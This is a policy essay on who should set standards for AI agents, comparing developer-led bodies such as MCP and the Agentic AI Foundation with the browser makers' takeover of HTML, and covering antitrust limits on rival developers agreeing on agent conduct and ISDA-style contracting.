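In October 2026 Bucknall and colleagues argued that many small design choices, each harmless alone, have left MCP and the AAIF in the hands of a few companies and their staff. One of MCP's lead maintainers also chairs the AAIF's technical committee, a core maintainer co-chairs it, and another core maintainer sits on both that committee and the governing board. The AAIF's charter has no policy on conflicts of interest. By contrast, Kubernetes, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project, has a steering committee that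 its contributors elect for two-year terms.

Bucknall and colleagues worry that a lead maintainer could favour an employer's models or block a feature that would help a competitor, and users would have no way to remove that person. They do not accuse anyone of abusing this power. Unhappy developers could copy the open code and start a rival protocol, but many of the companies that might pay for one already back MCP.

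Developers can answer that they know the systems best. Even ARI, a US advocacy group that opposes letting them write their own rules, accepts that the leading labs have deep technical expertise. In the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)'s *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon*, maintainers argued that standards should grow out of working software. Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, value the AAIF because it gave the protocols a shared home early, with processes for managing versions and checking conformance. The AAIF argues that direct competitors would support A2A together only if none of them controlled it. That may well be right, but eight companies can together dominate a group even if none of them controls it alone.

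The developers' expertise is a strong reason to let them set message formats, since a small team that builds agents every day will probably write a better format than a large committee would. It is a much weaker reason to let them define "agree", because knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify anyone to decide whether the shop or the courier should pay for a late delivery.

Developers also control the systems that would have to comply. OpenAI can change the behaviour of every agent that runs on its hosted models with one update, whereas a regulator can only order OpenAI to do so. Browser makers used a similar advantage when they took control of HTML from the W3C, the web's standards consortium. But a developer's control is limited because an agent's conduct also depends on the company that uses it. If the courier instructs its agent to promise Friday delivery to everyone, the model's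 developer may never find out. The Forum's June brief divides responsibility for agent security among developers, deployers, tool providers, third parties and users.

### Defectors and outsiders

Developers' record on voluntary promises is not encouraging. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading companies had published and updated fuller safety frameworks, but judged that these had "weak teeth". Some of these frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who decides. The companies published them as legal deadlines approached in the US and the EU, so the law may partly explain the improvement. ARI says that developers have backslid on safety commitments over the past year.

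If a developer breaks a rule about its agents' conduct, the harshest penalty a consortium can usually impose is expulsion. Because many violations would go undetected, that penalty would have to be heavy to deter cheating. A company expelled from the AAIF would lose its seats and some prestige, but it could go on using MCP, whose licence is open to everyone. Expelling a large member would also hurt the group, which would then cover fewer of the world's agents, so the threat is least believable against the companies whose cheating would matter most.

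Developers that never join are a different problem. Suppose agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, and 80% follow a rule to cooperate while the other 20% are outsiders that always defect. If the rule-followers cooperate with everyone, they average 2.4 and the outsiders average 4.2, so developers do better by staying outside. If the rule-followers cooperate only with agents they recognise as bound by the rule, they average 2.6 and the outsiders get 1. A developers' club could therefore make membership attractive if its members keep the rule and their agents can reliably identify one another. But rivals would then be jointly treating outsiders worse, which may breach competition law.

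Leading developers that set the rules could also keep competitors out. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that the planned standards authority is not expected to evaluate Meta or many open-model developers in its first round, though its standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers, who may have little part in writing the standards.

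Rules set by the leading developers are hard to apply to open-weight models, even when the developers of those models agree to them. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model and run it on their own machines. The developer can promise that the original model will keep its agreements, but not that every altered copy will.

### Judging the developers by the five tests

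The leading developers have enough legitimacy to set formats, but little to set rules about conduct. Anyone may propose a change to MCP, and the project expects its leads to explain their reasons publicly. But shops, couriers and car buyers have no guaranteed vote. The Gates Foundation, Mozilla and the US standards agency NIST are among the AAIF's newer members, but the Gates Foundation shares one seat with all the other gold members, and Mozilla and NIST, as associate members, have none.

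Speed is the developers' best result. A2A went from launch to a stable first version in 11 months, and MCP's maintainers replaced a flawed login method in eight. In the March 2025 version of MCP, applications registered themselves with servers through a method that many server developers struggled to implement safely. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study that found flaws in it on 96.6% of the servers tested. The maintainers switched to a different method in the November 2025 version but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work. Quick adoption had already made the mistake harder to remove.

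The risk of capture is high, though there is little evidence that it has happened. In April 2026 the security company OX Security disclosed that MCP's official toolkits pass certain start-up commands to the operating system without checking them. One proposed fix would have restricted applications to launching verified servers. Anthropic, which created MCP, replied that this was not a flaw in the protocol and that application developers were responsible for the safeguards. It had a respectable reason to refuse the fix, which would have broken the way every existing server of that type starts. But OX Security had no independent body within the project to appeal to.

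Controlling a format can also bring commercial power. In the summer of 2026, people from Microsoft, Google and the AI company Hugging Face published a protocol for finding agents' tools and services. Branscombe (2026) points out in *The protocol proliferation problem* that whoever controls how services are found can influence which ones are easy to find.

The AAIF has more reach in China than its leadership suggests. No platinum member is Chinese, but Alibaba joined as a gold member in August 2026, as AI Engineer notes, and Ant Group followed in October. More importantly, Chinese companies build products on A2A. Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to other apps, and Tencent is using it to connect WeChat to such assistants. American and Chinese firms can therefore share a message format, but using A2A doesn't commit either company to any rule about how its agents behave. The Frontier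 Model Forum's reach is narrower, since all six companies named above are American.

The developers' weakest point is their power to secure compliance. They could do a lot to make their own agents keep agreements, and a joint promise to do so would be worth having. But neither group has a rule requiring members' agents to keep agreements, and neither has shown that it could penalize a large member for breaking a rule.

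## What happened when browser makers took HTML away from the W3C?

Browser makers write the web standard that their own products follow, and AI developers might do the same for agents. In the 1990s the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership organisation, maintained HTML, the language of web pages. Today a group governed by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla maintains it, and the W3C mostly endorses the result. The change took 15 years, during which the browser makers lost two votes.

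### The vote against extending HTML

After HTML 4, the W3C decided to rebuild the language as XHTML, which followed the stricter grammar of XML, a general data format. It published the first XHTML standard in early 2000. W3C (2007) later acknowledged that browser makers were slow to adopt XHTML because so many existing pages used some form of HTML, and that web page authors therefore had little reason to switch.

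In June 2004 about 60 people attended a W3C workshop on web applications in San Jose. Two browser makers, Opera and Mozilla, wanted to extend HTML so that web pages could work more like ordinary programs. They lost a straw poll on this by 11 votes to 8, and another on a narrower version by 14 to 8. A plan to combine existing W3C formats, mainly for mobile devices, won 19 to 0. The polls were not binding, but the W3C did not intend to put any resources into extending HTML (W3C, 2004).

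Ian Hickson of Opera wrote afterwards that every browser maker at the workshop had favoured some version of the idea, but that other members easily outnumbered them. Hickson was on the losing side, but his account, preserved in W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions*, fits the W3C's own figures. The majority could refuse to extend HTML, but it could not make browser makers work on XHTML instead.

Two days after the workshop ended, Hickson announced the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG). According to the WHATWG, individuals from Apple, Mozilla and Opera founded the group. They did not set out to replace the W3C. The WHATWG's *WHAT open mailing list announcement* (2004) described a loose, unofficial collaboration that would write specifications in public and later submit them to a standards organisation.

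By 2006 Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor and the W3C's director, had conceded that the attempt to move the world to XML "didn't work". In a passage quoted in *Reinventing HTML*, he blamed this largely on browsers, which still accepted pages that broke the stricter rules. The W3C opened a new HTML group in March 2007 and told it to invite outsiders to participate and to pursue convergence with the WHATWG. For the next few years, Hickson edited a specification that both organisations published.

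### Two specifications for one language

The arrangement broke down because the two organisations wanted different documents. Hickson (2012) explained in *Update on the relationship between the WHATWG HTML living standard* that the WHATWG wanted to keep fixing errors and adding features, while the W3C wanted a stable snapshot that had passed through its formal process. The W3C appointed its own editor, and the two organisations copied the list of reported errors so each editor could work through it separately.

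Anyone who wrote web pages now had two sets of rules. Paciello Group (2012) warned that people trying to make their pages more accessible would increasingly struggle to know which set to follow.

The WHATWG had no formal governance or patent policy, and Microsoft, a major browser maker, was not fully taking part. Without a patent policy, a company could help write its own patented technique into a standard and later charge everyone who used it. WHATWG's *Further working mode changes* describes how Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla set up a steering group and a patent agreement in December 2017. Contributors now had to promise free licences for any patents covering their contributions. Van Kesteren (2017), a WHATWG editor, reported that Microsoft now felt comfortable participating.

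The W3C was still developing its own version of the DOM, the model through which a program reads and changes a web page. In 2018 its working group voted 14 to 12 to move a draft called DOM 4.1 closer to approval. Lifehacker reported that all four browser makers objected. In *Google Formal Objection to CR Transition of DOM4.1*, posted by the user henceproved, Google stated that Chrome would not implement the draft and that it knew of no other browser engine (the part of a browser that interprets pages and runs their code) that would.

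In practice, that objection meant the browser makers could stop the standard even if they lost the vote, because the W3C's own group needed multiple implementations to complete one. The W3C (2017) had also planned to re-examine the group's charter if fewer than three engine projects took part.

On 28 May 2019 the W3C and the WHATWG signed a memorandum that left the development of HTML and the DOM mainly to the WHATWG. Under its terms, the W3C dropped its plans for HTML 5.3 and DOM 4.1 (W3C, 2019). Most of the memorandum is a non-binding statement of intent, and either side can leave with nine months' notice. The W3C has nevertheless handed over six more specifications since then (W3C, 2021).

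### How the browser makers control the text

HTML is now a "living standard", a single text that changes continually and has no final version. In *Testing standards*, Van Kesteren (2017) compares the standard to software, which develops security problems if nobody maintains it. About every six months, the editor also publishes a snapshot called a Review Draft, mainly so that companies can check it for patents.

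Anyone can propose a change, but only the editor and the editor's deputies may alter the text. The WHATWG's *Workstream Policy* lets the Steering Group appoint, overrule or remove the editor. A new feature needs the support of at least two implementers, usually makers of browser engines. The HTML project's WHATWG checklist sets a stricter test of two interested implementers and none opposed. If contributors still disagree, the WHATWG expects the editor to choose the option that several implementers are most likely to support.

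These rules formalise a power that browser makers would have anyway. A feature in the standard does nothing for users until a browser includes it, and no WHATWG official can order Apple or Google to write the code. Even when two implementers support a feature, they are only expressing interest and may later drop it.

The WHATWG's *Steering Group Agreement* (2017) limits Steering Group membership to companies that build a major browser engine and distribute it widely. Existing members must agree unanimously to admit another. Opera, whose engineer led the 2004 revolt, stopped developing its own engine in 2013 and has no seat. Most contested decisions need two-thirds of the votes, or three of the four members, so any two companies can block a proposal. A single company that is outvoted can still decline to build the feature.

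### What the W3C kept and how appeals work

The W3C kept its other standards, including CSS, which controls how pages look. It can still develop extensions to HTML, and its specialist groups can raise concerns about matters such as accessibility and international text. It can also endorse a Review Draft as an official W3C Recommendation. That endorsement also depends on implementers, because the W3C treats any feature without two working implementations as information rather than a requirement.

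Suppose an accessibility group objects to a new HTML feature. The group first raises the objection with the WHATWG's editor, with help from the W3C's HTML group. If that fails, the HTML group can take the dispute to the Steering Group, and either side can ask the W3C's technical advisers for an opinion. Under the 2019 memorandum, the W3C's director then decides whether the objection is sound. If the director finds that it is, the W3C can refuse to endorse the draft, or it can publish a companion document if the disputed part is easy to separate.

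As a last resort, the W3C may publish its own version of HTML, and the WHATWG may then end the agreement. The W3C cannot compel a change to the WHATWG's text at any stage, and its threat to publish a rival version is weak because the same browser makers would have to implement it.

Individual contributors can also appeal to the Steering Group, but it decides at its "sole discretion". Robertson (2026), in *A W3C council must give reasons*, found that the Steering Group only has to give a decision, while a W3C council hearing an objection must also give written reasons. Published reasons matter most to people without a seat, who can use them to prepare a better case next time.

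### Faster repairs and fewer people deciding

The WHATWG's method has probably made the standard describe real browsers more accurately. *Improving interoperability* (WHATWG, 2017) describes how editors used to specify changes that browsers never shipped. To fix this, the WHATWG started writing tests alongside each change and reporting a bug to every browser that failed them. For one change, browser makers had fixed three of the four resulting bugs by the time the WHATWG described it. These are the WHATWG's own examples, and they don't show how much faster repairs became overall.

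Part of the closer match between the specification and browsers comes from editing the specification. When Chrome, Firefox and Safari all do something it does not describe, editors sometimes rewrite it, as atbrakhi (2026) explains in *Browsers Situationship*. This is often sensible, since changing three browsers could break millions of existing pages. But a standard can match the software perfectly and still leave out what some users need.

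In April 2024, for example, someone asked the WHATWG to give invisible and ambiguous characters easier names in HTML. Some invisible characters control the direction of Arabic and Hebrew text. The W3C's internationalisation group was seeking a response, but the WHATWG labelled the request as needing implementer interest, which meant it could not enter the standard until browser makers wanted it.

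Browser makers can use the same power to remove features, as the planned removal of XSLT, a language for turning XML data into web pages, shows. In August 2025 Mason Freed of Google asked the WHATWG whether browsers should drop it. Freed and Röttsches (2025), in *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser*, then cited security and set 17 November 2026 as the planned date for removing it from Chrome. Google's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* put one common use of XSLT at around 0.001%, although about 28% of the roughly 220 sites Google had surveyed did not work properly without XSLT.

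Tovey-Walsh (2025), in *Removing XSLT from the browser*, objected that thousands of pages at his software company, Saxonica, would break. He also saw a drift towards a web with only one kind of browser. *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT* (2025) replies that browser makers had discussed the idea since the early 2010s. Firefox and Apple's WebKit project also planned to remove XSLT, so the charge that Google acted alone is too strong. Whether one company or three made the decision matters little to Saxonica, which had no vote.

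A dominant browser maker can also ship a feature before the others agree to it. *Pushing Standards* (Mullenweg, 2026) describes a Google feature that the publishing system WordPress used to process images and video on people's own devices. When WordPress released this, the feature worked only in browsers built on Google's engine, and Mozilla and Apple were reluctant to support it. Mozilla later became willing to support it, and Apple's WebKit team withdrew its initial concerns. The feature may well be good for users, but Google's early release, backed by WordPress, put pressure on the others that a small browser maker could not have created.

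Few competing engines exist to limit this power. Microsoft rebuilt its browser on Google's engine, so the Steering Group's four companies now represent three major engines. iPhone users have even less choice. Open Web Advocacy's *Let browsers compete on iOS*, a campaign letter from late 2026, reports that no browser maker has managed to move its EU iPhone users off Apple's engine, despite a law meant to allow it. Apple can therefore keep a feature off iPhones by declining to build it.

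### Why agents are a harder case than browsers

AI developers have much the same veto as browser makers. If a standards body decided that "agree" creates a duty to deliver, but the leading developers did not build agents that honoured that duty, the courier's agent would behave as before. The companies that control the Agentic AI Foundation could also refuse to implement a rule, even if most of its members wanted it. A body that tries to govern agents without these companies risks repeating the W3C's experience with XHTML.

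However, the web is a fairly easy place to give implementers a veto, because most browsers try to show the same pages. Apple gains little if a news site looks different in Safari than in Chrome. When a browser gets a page wrong, its user can often see the problem and switch to another browser. Browser makers do sometimes gain from holding the web back. For example, Open Web Advocacy argues that Apple's limits on web apps protect its App Store. But for most of HTML, the interests of different browsers' users don't conflict.

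Agents often act for people whose interests conflict. Suppose a proposed rule would make a seller's agent honour any quoted price for 24 hours, and that this would save buyers $30 per deal and cost sellers $10, for a net gain of $20. But if the largest developers earned most of their money from sellers, they might decline to implement the rule, and it would fail under a two-implementer requirement. Two developers could easily be willing to implement a rule that let sellers withdraw a quote at any moment.

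This bias would be weaker if each developer served both sides equally, because it would have reason to prefer the rule that creates more value overall. OpenAI, for instance, sells to both businesses and shoppers. But a large retailer can negotiate its contract or switch to another developer, while a single shopper can do little. The shopper may not notice the harm, since a slightly worse price looks like an ordinary price.

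Yasskin and Capadisli (2026) argue in *User Agents*, a note from the W3C's technical advisers, that software acting for a person, such as a browser, owes that person protection, honesty and loyalty, and should put its user first when interests conflict. That is a good rule for the car buyer's assistant. But if the dealership's agent follows it too, each will push for its own side, and somebody still has to decide what the two agents owe each other.

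The two-implementer test is still useful for message formats because it keeps out features that nobody will build. For rules of conduct, it measures only whether the companies bound by a rule are willing to follow it. Shoppers' interest in firm quotes would need separate protection, such as a vote for consumer groups. Developers would also need some outside pressure to build what that vote approved, because the W3C held votes too and browser makers did not have to build what it approved.

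## What does competition law let rival developers agree on?

When AI developers write a rule together, competitors are agreeing on how their products will behave, and competition law can restrict such agreements. The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade, but courts apply this only to unreasonable restraints. People who fix prices can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers or rivals who win a private lawsuit normally collect three times what they lost.

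Some agreements, such as fixing prices, rigging bids or dividing up customers, are illegal per se. The plaintiff has to prove that the agreement existed, and the defendants can't argue that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The defendants can reply that it also helps competition, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well.

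Courts usually judge standard-setting under the rule of reason because it often helps buyers. For example, a common format lets a small company's agent work with everyone else's. But the Supreme Court observed in 1988 that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. Whether a standard is lawful therefore depends largely on whether the process keeps firms with a stake in the result from rigging it.

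Safety may not justify an agreement between rivals that restricts competition. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ethics rule against competitive bidding. The society had argued that cheap bids lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that defendants can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case may prevent courts from weighing AI safety against lost competition. Developers have a stronger defence if they can show that a rule improves competition, for instance by making quotes easier to compare.

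### Three cases about standards

Radiant Burners made a gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and makers of rival burners, twice refused it a seal of approval. Radiant alleged that the tests were not objective, that its rivals influenced them, and that the utilities would not supply gas for its burner. The lower courts dismissed the case because Radiant had not shown harm to the public. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court revived it, holding that a joint refusal to supply gas, as Radiant alleged, would be illegal per se. The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true. It has since narrowed the per se rule for boycotts, mainly to cases where a powerful group cuts a competitor off from something needed to compete.

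*ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that shuts off a boiler when its water runs low. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the boiler safety code, and an executive of McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of these devices, was vice-chairman of the relevant subcommittee. He and the chairman helped plan a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, met the code. The chairman then drafted ASME's reply, which implied that such a device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

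The Supreme Court held ASME liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though ASME had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The Court reasoned that liability gives a standards organisation a reason to police its own people. The Agentic AI Foundation looks exposed to this kind of claim because employees of competing companies run its committees and its charter has no policy on conflicts of interest.

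*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned plastic conduit, tubing that protects electrical wires. A private fire-safety association was about to vote on adding it to a model electrical code that many states and cities routinely adopted. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers did not break any of the association's rules.

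Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit maker, argued that it was in effect lobbying governments, which antitrust law protects. The Supreme Court disagreed because Allied had helped set a standard inside a private association of market participants, and that standard hurt plastic conduit sales even apart from its adoption by governments. Direct lobbying is still protected, so AI developers are freer to ask Congress to ban uncertified agents than to agree among themselves to refuse them.

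### What the 2004 Act protects

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 reduced the risk for organisations in ASME's position. It requires courts to judge their standards work under the rule of reason. If an organisation notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting that work, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not three times as much. A court can also make a plaintiff who brings a frivolous claim pay the organisation's legal costs.

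To qualify, an organisation needs open participation, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. The MCP project would probably struggle to qualify because its two lead maintainers can veto any decision. The Act also excludes price-fixing, market division and exchanges of price or cost information not reasonably needed for the standard.

The Act's definition of a standards organisation expressly excludes the parties taking part in it. Congress sensibly left the threat of triple damages on the firms most tempted to cheat, since McDonnell & Miller, not ASME, gained when Hydrolevel lost customers. Even if an agent standards body qualified under the Act, Google or OpenAI could still face triple damages for its own conduct there.

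### Missing guidance and the proposed AI exemption

From 2000 the two US agencies also had guidelines on how they judged collaborations among competitors, covering joint ventures and information sharing, as Pillsbury explains. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson later complained that this "left millions of businesses in the dark", as quoted by Berger. The guidelines would have given the leading AI developers limited reassurance, because the safety zone generally covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of any affected market, and the leading developers would presumably exceed that.

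The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on 23 February 2026. The American Action Forum notes that they advised businesses to consult the statutes and case law in the meantime. The comment period closed in late May, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ, FTC Must Update Antitrust Guidelines to Uphold Sherman Act* (2026). The agencies appear not to have issued replacement guidance by mid-November. At that point, most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had consulted opposed an exemption for AI, but several still wanted guidance.

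Congress had enacted no AI exemption from antitrust law by September, although Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an exemption in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Their bill would let companies share information about serious AI security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit an AI system because of such a risk, if they first notify the Justice Department in writing. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and solely to address the risk.

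The listed risks include weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI. The bill would not cover a rule against misquoting the price of a car, and it is less clear whether it would cover a rule to refuse agents that might disable a power grid. Its information-sharing part explicitly does not permit boycotts, but there is no such statement for agreements to limit an AI system's use. The notices would also be secret, so a developer shut out by such an agreement might never see the reasons.

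The Trump administration has resisted the exemption. Ferguson said in a speech, giving his personal opinion, that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, because having both could protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

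### The European conditions

EU law forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition by their object or their effect, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines explain how this applies to standards. A standardisation agreement normally doesn't restrict competition if it meets four conditions:

- participation is unrestricted
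- the procedure for adopting the standard is transparent
- nobody has to comply with the standard
- anyone can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms

If an agreement fails to meet a condition, the Commission looks at its likely effects rather than treating it as automatically illegal. The companies can still defend it by showing that the restriction is indispensable to real benefits, that consumers get a fair share of those benefits, and that enough competition remains.

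The condition that compliance be voluntary suits message formats, but a rule against cheating does little if cheats can opt out. A standards body could probably address this by letting each firm choose whether to adopt the rule, while requiring any firm that advertises its compliance to follow it.

European law also prohibits rivals from agreeing not to outperform a legal minimum. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler also took part but escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. All three had technology that cleaned diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, they agreed on the sizes of their AdBlue tanks and told one another that none would clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although the technology allowed it. The Commission had never before treated collusion over technical development alone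 as a cartel.

The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' other cooperation, including a standard neck for filling the AdBlue tank. A shared format for reporting agents' failures resembles the standard filler neck. An agreement that no developer will make its agents more honest than the standard requires is closer to the carmakers' agreement on exhaust cleaning. Rules of conduct should therefore set a minimum and leave developers free to compete to exceed it.

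### Four possible clauses

Suppose the leading developers drafted an agreement with four clauses. The ratings below are estimates because no court has ruled on an agreement like this.

| Clause | Likely US test | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every quote states its price, currency and expiry time in a common format | Rule of reason | Low |
| No agent may knowingly deceive another agent | Rule of reason | Fairly low |
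| Members' agents refuse to deal with any agent that fails certification | Rule of reason, but possibly illegal per se | High |
| Agents split the gains from every deal equally between buyer and seller | Probably illegal per se | Very high |

The common format helps buyers compare offers without setting the price. The developers could still face competition claims for keeping a rival out of the drafting, hiding a patent that everyone would need, or forbidding members to support other formats.

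A ban on deception also helps buyers, and much commercial deception is already illegal. The legal risk depends on how the developers define deception. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court considered a dentists' association that restricted advertisements for discounts, supposedly to stop misleading claims. The FTC objected that the rules also suppressed honest price advertising. The Court decided that the rules might plausibly protect patients and that the lower court should have analyzed them more fully. A rule against false quotes should be fairly safe, but a rule that made each dealership's agent reveal its lowest price to the other dealerships would invite collusion, even if it were meant to promote honesty.

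A rule against dealing with uncertified agents is a joint refusal to deal, as in *Radiant Burners*. If members' agents handle most of a market's deals, a developer without a certificate may have nobody to trade with. The same pressure would make developers comply, so the rule's legal risk is greatest when it is most effective. Under the 2023 Guidelines, a trade association that sets a standard and pressures others not to sell non-compliant products restricts competition by object, so the Commission needn't prove any actual effect.

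The developers could reduce the risk by using independent testers, publishing objective criteria, charging outsiders the same fee and allowing appeals. Better still, the certifier could publish its results and let each business decide which agents to deal with. The sanction would be weaker, but a dealership that knew an agent had failed honesty tests would have its own reasons to avoid it.

### When cooperation is collusion

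Requiring agents to split the gains equally can raise prices when sellers compete, even though it sounds fair when one buyer bargains with one seller. Suppose the car buyer's assistant will pay up to $35,000 and each of the three dealerships can supply the sedan for $31,000. Competition should push the price down towards $31,000. If every agent has to split the $4,000 gain equally, all three dealerships quote $33,000, and the buyer pays about $2,000 more.

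Courts would probably treat the formula as price-fixing, even though it names no price. Good intentions would not be a defense. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Supreme Court held that doctors' agreements on maximum fees were illegal per se, although the doctors said the agreements kept costs down. A buyer and a seller may agree to split the gains from their own deal, but a legal problem arises when competing sellers agree among themselves to do so with every buyer.

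A case from Lithuania suggests that dealerships could be liable for collusion even though the AI developers that set the rule don't sell cars. The operator of a booking system shared by many travel agencies sent them a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, and then changed the software to apply it. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they had distanced themselves from the plan, for instance by objecting publicly. A dealership that installs an agent with a published profit-splitting rule, knowing that its competitors have installed it too, would be in a similar position. The developer that supplied the rule could also be liable.

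Commitment devices make cartels more stable. Suppose three dealerships agree to charge $33,000 per car, and each sells ten cars a month and earns $20,000. A dealership that secretly cut its price by $100 could win all 30 buyers and earn $57,000, which is why many cartels collapse. But if the dealerships' agents can read one another's pricing programs, as in Tennenholtz's model, the other two see the cut and match it before anyone buys. The dealership that cut its price then still sells ten cars and earns only $19,000.

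A standard could forbid agents for competing sellers from making commitments to each other about price. To follow this rule, an agent would need to identify whether the other agent is acting as a competing seller or a buyer. That can change from one deal to the next, since car dealerships, for example, also buy cars from each other.

Without any standard, three agents might separately learn that undercutting each other is unprofitable. This is hard to challenge under US law because the Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade requires an agreement, and parallel pricing alone doesn't prove one. A shared rule about prices would provide that evidence. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has made clear that using software is no excuse. In the third quarter of 2026, the department reached another proposed settlement with a large landlord in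 its case against RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords.

### Does competition law prevent safety work?

Just Security reports that employees of some leading developers privately call their lawyers' antitrust worries a central reason the companies don't collaborate more. Lawfare argues that perceived risk alone can deter a cautious company from a lawful project. Felstead (2025) makes a similar case for joint testing and shared resources in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked the antitrust agencies for explicit safe harbours.

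In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the industry slow down AI development together and said that certain safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies needn't wait for one. Within a week, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The complaint rests almost entirely on public statements. It even cites the talk of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The claim may well fail, but a cautious lawyer could reasonably conclude that even asking for permission is risky.

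Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. The companies' conduct is the best evidence for Miller's view. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement three months after the agencies withdrew the guidelines, and Stan reports that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks before the lawsuit.

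Competition law therefore probably discourages some cooperation, particularly on when to release models or how fast to develop them. The private remarks are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company that doesn't want to cooperate can use legal risk as an excuse. There is little sign that antitrust fears have held back work on message formats, since direct competitors built MCP and A2A together in public.

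To stay within competition law, firms that work on standards together usually circulate an agenda before each meeting, have a lawyer attend, keep minutes, and ban talk about prices, customers and unreleased products. If they need to pool sensitive data, they can give it to an independent party that returns only totals. They can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Neither would stop private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers from suing.

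Agent standards must also require whoever holds an agent's logs to keep them from competing sellers. The logs that prove whether the agent kept its promises also contain the prices it agreed to.

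## Could developers bind one another by contract, as banks do?

A consortium can usually do no more than expel a member that breaks its rules, but a firm that breaks a contract may have to pay damages. Lawyers call it private ordering when parties write their own rules and enforce them through the courts or by refusing further business. Banks run one of the world's largest markets mostly this way, and AI developers could try to copy them.

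That market is in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else. In an interest-rate swap, one firm might pay another a fixed rate on $100 million for five years and receive a rate that moves with the market. *Hardwired Conflicts* (Awrey, 2013) cites estimates that the sums underlying privately traded derivatives grew from about $3.45 trillion in 1990 to $639 trillion in 2012. It attributes part of that growth to the standard contracts of the industry's trade group, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA).

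Two firms sign ISDA's Master Agreement once, and it then covers their later trades. It specifies which events count as a default, when a firm may end the contract early, and how to calculate what each side then owes. The firms can adjust these terms in a schedule, and a short confirmation records the details of each trade. A shop and a courier could use the same structure. They would decide once what "agree" means and who pays if a delivery is late, and their agents would negotiate only the address, date and price.

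### One letter instead of 190 amendments

Contracts between pairs of firms are hard to update. If 20 firms all trade with one another, a change to the standard terms needs 190 amendments, one for each pair. ISDA avoids this by publishing a set of amendments, called a protocol. A firm signs one letter accepting them, and this changes its contracts with every other firm that signs. Twenty firms then need 20 letters, and a newcomer needs one letter instead of 20 amendments. GlobalCapital's *ISDA's 2002 Master Agreement Protocol* reports that more than 1,100 market participants signed the first protocol, which dealt with the arrival of the euro.

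ISDA (2003) explained the rules of a later protocol, which any firm could sign for $500, whether or not it belonged to ISDA. Each of the protocol's 18 annexes applied between two firms only if both had chosen it. Nobody could edit the wording, but two firms could negotiate different terms between themselves. ISDA published the signed letters, so everyone could see who had signed. A firm could withdraw before the deadline, but this affected only its contracts with later signatories.

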